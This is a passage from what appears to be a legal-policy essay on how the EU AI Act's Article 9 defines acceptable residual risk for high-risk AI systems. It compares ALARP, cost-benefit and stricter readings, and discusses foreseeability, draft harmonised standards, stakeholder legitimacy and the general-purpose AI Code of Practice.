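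Fraser and Suzor argue that the difficulty arises partly because lawyers tend to treat the hazard as a specific faulty output and then search for its technical cause. They instead define the hazard as a set of social and technical conditions that make harm likely, including what the system enables people to do, the setting in which they use it and how organisations arrange the work around it. Using case studies of harms and near misses, they identify what different participants in the chain could reasonably foresee and what kinds of care each could take.

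The idea comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents in systems partly run by software. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which builds on the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson, explains the field's central assumption that technical choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe. The analysis also has to cover the people affected and the institutions around the system.

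In *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability*, an article for an Australian news site, Fraser applies similar reasoning to companion chatbots, some of whose users became emotionally dependent on them and then harmed themselves. Some companies marketed these products to people with mental illness, made them available to children and let users choose abusive personas. Computer scientists have also known since the 1960s that people grow attached to even very simple conversational programs. Fraser argues that these facts made manipulation, dependency and incitement to self-harm reasonably foreseeable, even though no developer could have predicted the exact messages. One American lawsuit over a teenager's suicide accordingly focuses on human choices, including negligent marketing and a failure to warn.

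Other scholars of American negligence law reach similar conclusions. In *Negligence Law Should Address the Foreseeability of Harms*, an article on autonomous AI agents, Abungu (2026) expects developers to argue that they could not foresee an injury because it came about in a novel or obscure way. Abungu argues that accepting this defence would misallocate responsibility. Choi also thinks the exact way an injury happens is unimportant if the developer should have foreseen its general nature.

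Applying this approach to admissions reveals more possible precautions. The provider may not be able to predict which applicant its software will misjudge, but it can foresee problems if the software shows a single score, with no indication of uncertainty, to overworked staff who have no time to read the file. The provider could change the display or refuse to support automatic rejection. The university could give staff more time and let applicants appeal. Measure C costs €40,000 for each error it prevents. An appeal procedure might catch some of the same errors for much less, but a provider that considers only its own software would never compare the two.

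Dividing the duties this way creates a risk that each party will rely on the others. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2026), in *From Liability Gaps to Liability Overlaps*, propose overlapping responsibilities instead. In their account, development, deployment and use are not clearly separate stages, and many participants have some control but none has complete control. Under such a scheme, an appeal procedure at the university would not by itself excuse the provider from improving the software.

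The wider view of foreseeability also makes precautions harder to weigh. A provider can measure how often its software misjudges test files, but it has no comparable figure for the chance that tired staff will follow a bad score. It also has many more precautions to consider once working conditions and appeal procedures count. It therefore needs a rule for when to stop adding precautions even more than before, but has less of the evidence that a formula like Hand's requires.

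## What the enacted law permits and who decides

The enacted Article 9(5) requires a provider to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development, until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". The first phrase was in the Parliament's draft, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred it to "as far as possible" (AFAP), partly because the Commission had no record of interpreting it literally. But they thought it workable only with some "reading down" in light of the draft's other references to reasonableness. The legislators kept the strict phrase but dropped two of the provisions that would have softened it: the word "reasonably" before "judged" and the weighing of safety measures against a system's benefits. A provider that wants to take cost into account therefore has to justify doing so from the remaining text.

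### What the surviving words allow

The most promising of these is "reasonably" in Article 9(3). In the text reproduced by the AI Act Explorer, a Future of Life Institute website, the article covers only risks that design, development or technical information may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate. But the word determines only which risks the article covers and does not limit how far the provider must reduce them. For example, better training data would reasonably reduce wrongful rejections by admissions software, so Article 9 covers them. The provider must then reduce them as far as technically feasible, whatever each further measure costs.

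A provider might answer that the errors left after each measure are a new risk, which Article 9 stops covering once it becomes too expensive to reduce. That reading would make cost relevant, but it would also exempt the harms that are hardest to reduce from the acceptability test. It seems more likely that the legislators wanted to avoid making providers responsible for risks that only somebody else, such as the university, can control.

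The other two phrases offer less. Measures must be "appropriate and targeted", but Article 9(5) lists what a provider must ensure when choosing "the most appropriate" ones, and technical feasibility comes first. The "appropriate balance" in Article 9(4) concerns the combined effect of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. For example, a provider may need data on applicants' ethnicity to detect bias, which means some loss of privacy for them. Article 9(4) helps with that conflict but does not mention the provider's budget.

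Better support comes from outside Article 9. A recital calls for measures that are "proportionate and effective", and proportionality is a general principle of EU law. Ebers (2024) argues in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission and the member states must respect it when they implement the Act. An authority would therefore struggle to justify demanding a measure that cost millions and prevented only a few minor errors. But proportionality does not clearly entitle a provider to refuse a measure that costs slightly more than the harm it prevents.

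### Cost–benefit analysis, ALARP or neither

Scholars disagree about the cases in between. Some take a law-and-economics approach to Article 9 and argue that the legislators made room for cost–benefit analysis when they deleted AFAP. In their view, "technically feasible" tells providers to address risks through design where they can, but sets no level of safety, and "appropriate" is too broad to set one. The required level therefore depends on "acceptable", which they interpret in light of the Act's purposes, including support for innovation. On this reading, a provider must keep adding measures as long as the next one costs less than the harm it prevents. They argue that a stricter rule would waste money and might keep useful systems off the market.

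They add a risk–benefit check. Once the provider has taken every worthwhile measure, it compares the remaining risk with the system's usefulness to society. A diagnostic system might pass with a risk that would be unacceptable in software for recreational boats. This is close to Fraser and Bello y Villarino's proposal but lacks its weighting towards caution. The admissions provider could refuse measure B, which cost twice as much as the harm it prevented.

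On the economic reading, "in as far as technically feasible" only specifies where providers must act, but it is then hard to see why the legislators included a phrase about how far. The purpose of supporting innovation does not favour plain cost–benefit analysis in particular, because the Act gives equal weight to protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and ALARP also takes cost into account. The break with AFAP is also less obvious than this reading assumes, since the AI Act Explorer still summarises the duty as reducing risks "as much as possible".

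Ebers is more doubtful that the Act lets a provider consider benefits at all. Some opaque medical systems, such as deep neural networks, are more accurate than systems whose reasoning a doctor can follow. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, a manufacturer can justify the opacity by showing that the benefits outweigh it. Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act permits the same trade-off, since it deals only with risks and their prevention. Article 7 strengthens this doubt because it requires the Commission to consider "the magnitude and likelihood of benefit" before adding a use to the high-risk list, whereas Article 9 does not refer to benefits.

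Ebers considers this omission a defect and wants the Act implemented in a way that balances risk reduction against its costs. The article acknowledges support from CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, though Ebers describes the research as independent. But Ebers also notes, following other scholars, that conduct either violates a fundamental right or does not, and that even immense harm to one person can be negligible in a calculation for society as a whole. This is a good reason not to accept unlawful discrimination in exchange for other benefits. The argument is weaker for random errors in admissions, which may be unfair to the applicant without violating a right, and which a provider can reduce but probably never eliminate.

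Others read Article 9(5) as requiring ALARP, with its test of gross disproportion, and expect the provider to explain why the remaining risk is tolerable. Because the Act refers to the state of the art, a risk that is acceptable today may become unacceptable when a better technique is available. Supporters of this reading treat "as far as possible" and ALARP as practically the same, but the Commission denied this when it objected to the medical device standard in 2010. The Act also doesn't mention gross disproportion.

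Even so, ALARP fits the enacted text best. It gives "technically feasible" some force, because a provider must do more than plain cost–benefit analysis would require, and it is consistent with proportionality, because the provider may stop reducing risk at some point. It is also the compromise that Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggested. But it gives little guidance on how a system's benefits affect whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", and a court could reasonably prefer one of the other readings.

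### Reviewing the decision or its outcome

Whichever reading prevails, a provider will need evidence that it applied the rule honestly. The law-and-economics scholars recommend that providers measure as many risks as possible, each with several metrics chosen in advance, and explain in writing how they resolved conflicts between them. They worry that a company relying on numbers alone would pick the metric that makes its product look best. Admissions software that wrongly rejects 12 per cent of qualified applicants from one ethnic group can still have a low overall error rate. Having to report both figures and defend the difference would prevent a provider from relying only on the better one.

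They also propose a limit on what courts and regulators may review. People who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how likely it was beforehand, and to assume that a bad result came from a bad decision. Company law deals with this through the business judgment rule, under which a court doesn't second-guess directors who acted in good faith and on sufficient information. Under Article 9, the same rule would have courts and regulators focus on the provider's records, its choice of metrics and its internal organisation. A provider that had investigated properly would not be at fault merely because a remote risk materialised.

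This would protect careful companies from unfair blame, but the analogy is weak on the most important point, which is who bears the risk and who benefits. Directors mainly risk their own company's money, and its shareholders gain if the risk pays off, whereas rejected applicants have no share in the provider's profits. Supporters of the proposal concede that the business judgment rule was not made for duties to third parties, but reply that hindsight distorts review of both kinds of decision equally. For many high-risk systems, hindsight may distort review only a little. The admissions provider knows before release roughly how many qualified people its software will reject, so a court can assess its decision without hindsight.

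A court that reviewed only the process would also never decide whether 150 wrongful rejections a year are too many. Unless someone else decided that, the provider's own answer would stand.

### The argument from legitimacy

Fraser and Bello y Villarino think a provider's judgment of acceptable risk should not be enough by itself. In 2000 the Commission called judging an acceptable level of risk "an eminently political responsibility". In practice, AFAP leaves this political question, which it seems to avoid, to standards bodies and large companies that nobody appointed to decide it. One such company is Google, whose tolerance of risk shifted with the competition.

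The authors doubt that standards bodies are a suitable substitute. Their members are typically technology industry insiders, and the bodies have little experience with human rights. They usually set engineering rules, not rules for trade-offs between people's interests. Civil society groups also find it hard to take part. The authors cite Galvagna's work for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Galvagna found that these groups lacked money, often did not meet the eligibility rules, had little influence once admitted and knew little about how the process worked. Galvagna recommended public funding for individual participants and for a central hub to support them.

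They therefore demand that people affected by AI systems have a say in what counts as acceptable, and that regulators with political legitimacy guide the judgment or make it themselves. The Parliament's draft partly met both demands. It would have involved "experts and external stakeholders" in design when relevant, broadened participation in writing standards, and had the Commission issue guidance with help from a new AI Office. If the standards neglected fundamental rights, the Commission could also have imposed "common specifications", technical rules of its own.

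Their own preferred test needs this support as much as AFAP does. Under a reasonableness test the provider still decides, and although it must give reasons, a company can argue articulately for a self-serving choice. Participation is also hard to organise. Nobody knows before release which applicants the software will reject, so students' unions or equality bodies would have to speak for them. These groups may disagree, since some applicants would gain from faster or more consistent decisions. Consultation would reveal such conflicts to the provider or the regulator, but someone would still have to resolve them.

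The enacted Article 9 gives stakeholders no role. The idea remains in a recital, under which a provider choosing its measures should document and explain its choices and, when relevant, involve experts and external stakeholders. A recital can guide a court's interpretation but does not create a duty, so a provider would probably not break the law just by consulting nobody.

### The draft standard

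The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have since drafted a standard for Article 9, *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026). It requires providers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. It sets out one process for choosing criteria for individual risks and another for the overall risk, and makes management responsible for the policy behind those criteria. Its annexes on fundamental rights and objective evidence are "informative", meaning they contain no binding requirements.

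The draft defines objective evidence as "data supporting the existence or verity of something". A provider can use data to find that its software wrongly rejects 2 per cent of qualified applicants, adopt that rate as its limit, and test against it. The limit would be objective in that anyone could check whether the software met it, but no data could establish that 2 per cent was the right limit.

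The draft is clearer about the state of the art, which it describes as what is "currently and generally accepted as good practice in technology". This suggests that the term means the usual precautions rather than the best available ones. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought it had acquired this meaning for medical devices. The draft also borrows openly from device regulation in other places. Its introduction refers to established principles of product safety, and its definition of a risk management file comes directly from the device standard, EN ISO 14971.

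They were only partly right to fear that standards bodies would make public choices without the authority to do so. The standards bodies have declined to set levels of acceptable risk, and a single level could hardly suit both admissions software and medical devices. But this leaves the choice to the provider, which has even less authority to make it. If the Official Journal cites the standard, a provider could argue that it has complied with the law because it chose its limit by the correct procedure.

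The text is not final. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the drafters finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission with a revised scope before the public enquiry. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, dates the submission to enquiry to 7 May 2026 and lists publication for 30 March 2027, about eight months before the duties begin for systems such as admissions software. The entry's Slovenian description, apparently left over from an earlier version, addresses organisations and individuals that provide, use or are affected by AI, while the current scope addresses only organisations that provide it. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the public in Germany could comment from 11 September to 11 November 2026.

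Another standard from the same committee, EN 18286, is further along. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Official Journal cited it as the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI. It covers quality management, the internal procedures a company uses to keep its products compliant, and does not address which risks are acceptable.

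Civil society has had some part in this work. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, an account of the enquiry on EN 18286, adamleonsmith explains that participating countries vote and comment on a draft, while liaison organisations can comment. The committee has 17 partner or liaison organisations, including the trade union confederation, the consumer group ANEC and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. Equinet could plausibly speak for applicants whom software rejects because of their ethnic origin. But the right to comment is much weaker than a vote, and the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has asked the Commission to make the process more transparent. The Ombudsman's notice, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), appeared on 27 November, after the German consultation had closed.

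The Commission could still supply the missing judgment. Article 96 provides for guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 9. But according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026), the draft guidelines published in May 2026 dealt only with which systems count as high-risk, and guidance on providers' obligations was to follow. The Act's Advisory Forum, through which stakeholders advise the Commission, could contribute. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the forum elected one co-chair from a civil society organisation and one from a business in November. Guidelines could state whether ALARP applies, which harms a provider may not trade against cost, and whom the provider should consult before fixing its limits, without setting a numerical limit for every product.

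### Systemic risk from general-purpose models

The same question arises for general-purpose AI models, which companies can build into many different products. The AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of the most capable ones because of their "systemic risk", meaning possible serious effects on the EU market or society. Ebers objected in 2024 that nobody can quantify such a risk in the way they can quantify the probability of a particular injury, and that providers had no guidance on what it included. The EU published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help providers show that they comply with the Act.

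Under the Code, each provider explains in a written framework how it will decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable. The Code does not prescribe risk tiers, and the provider normally defines its own measurable ones based on what a model can do, such as how much it could help somebody make a biological weapon. The provider must allow a safety margin for uncertainty, justify its approach and go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.

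The objection to AFAP has little force here, because the provider commits in advance to a point at which it must stop. The safety margin also builds in some of the caution that Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted. But their concern about legitimacy does apply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report interpreting another part of the Code, describes four responsibilities that a provider must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. It also says the people who hold them should take a "reasoned and balanced approach to risk". Those people answer to the provider's own management, which is under commercial pressure to release the model.

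Regulators are in a stronger position with general-purpose models than with admissions software. A provider that signs the Code must give the AI Office its framework, so the office can question a risk tier before anyone is harmed. The maker of admissions software can usually certify its own product without showing a regulator its criteria. Public review also matters more for general-purpose models, because no company can consult everyone a systemic risk might affect, whereas a university can at least ask students about an admissions system.
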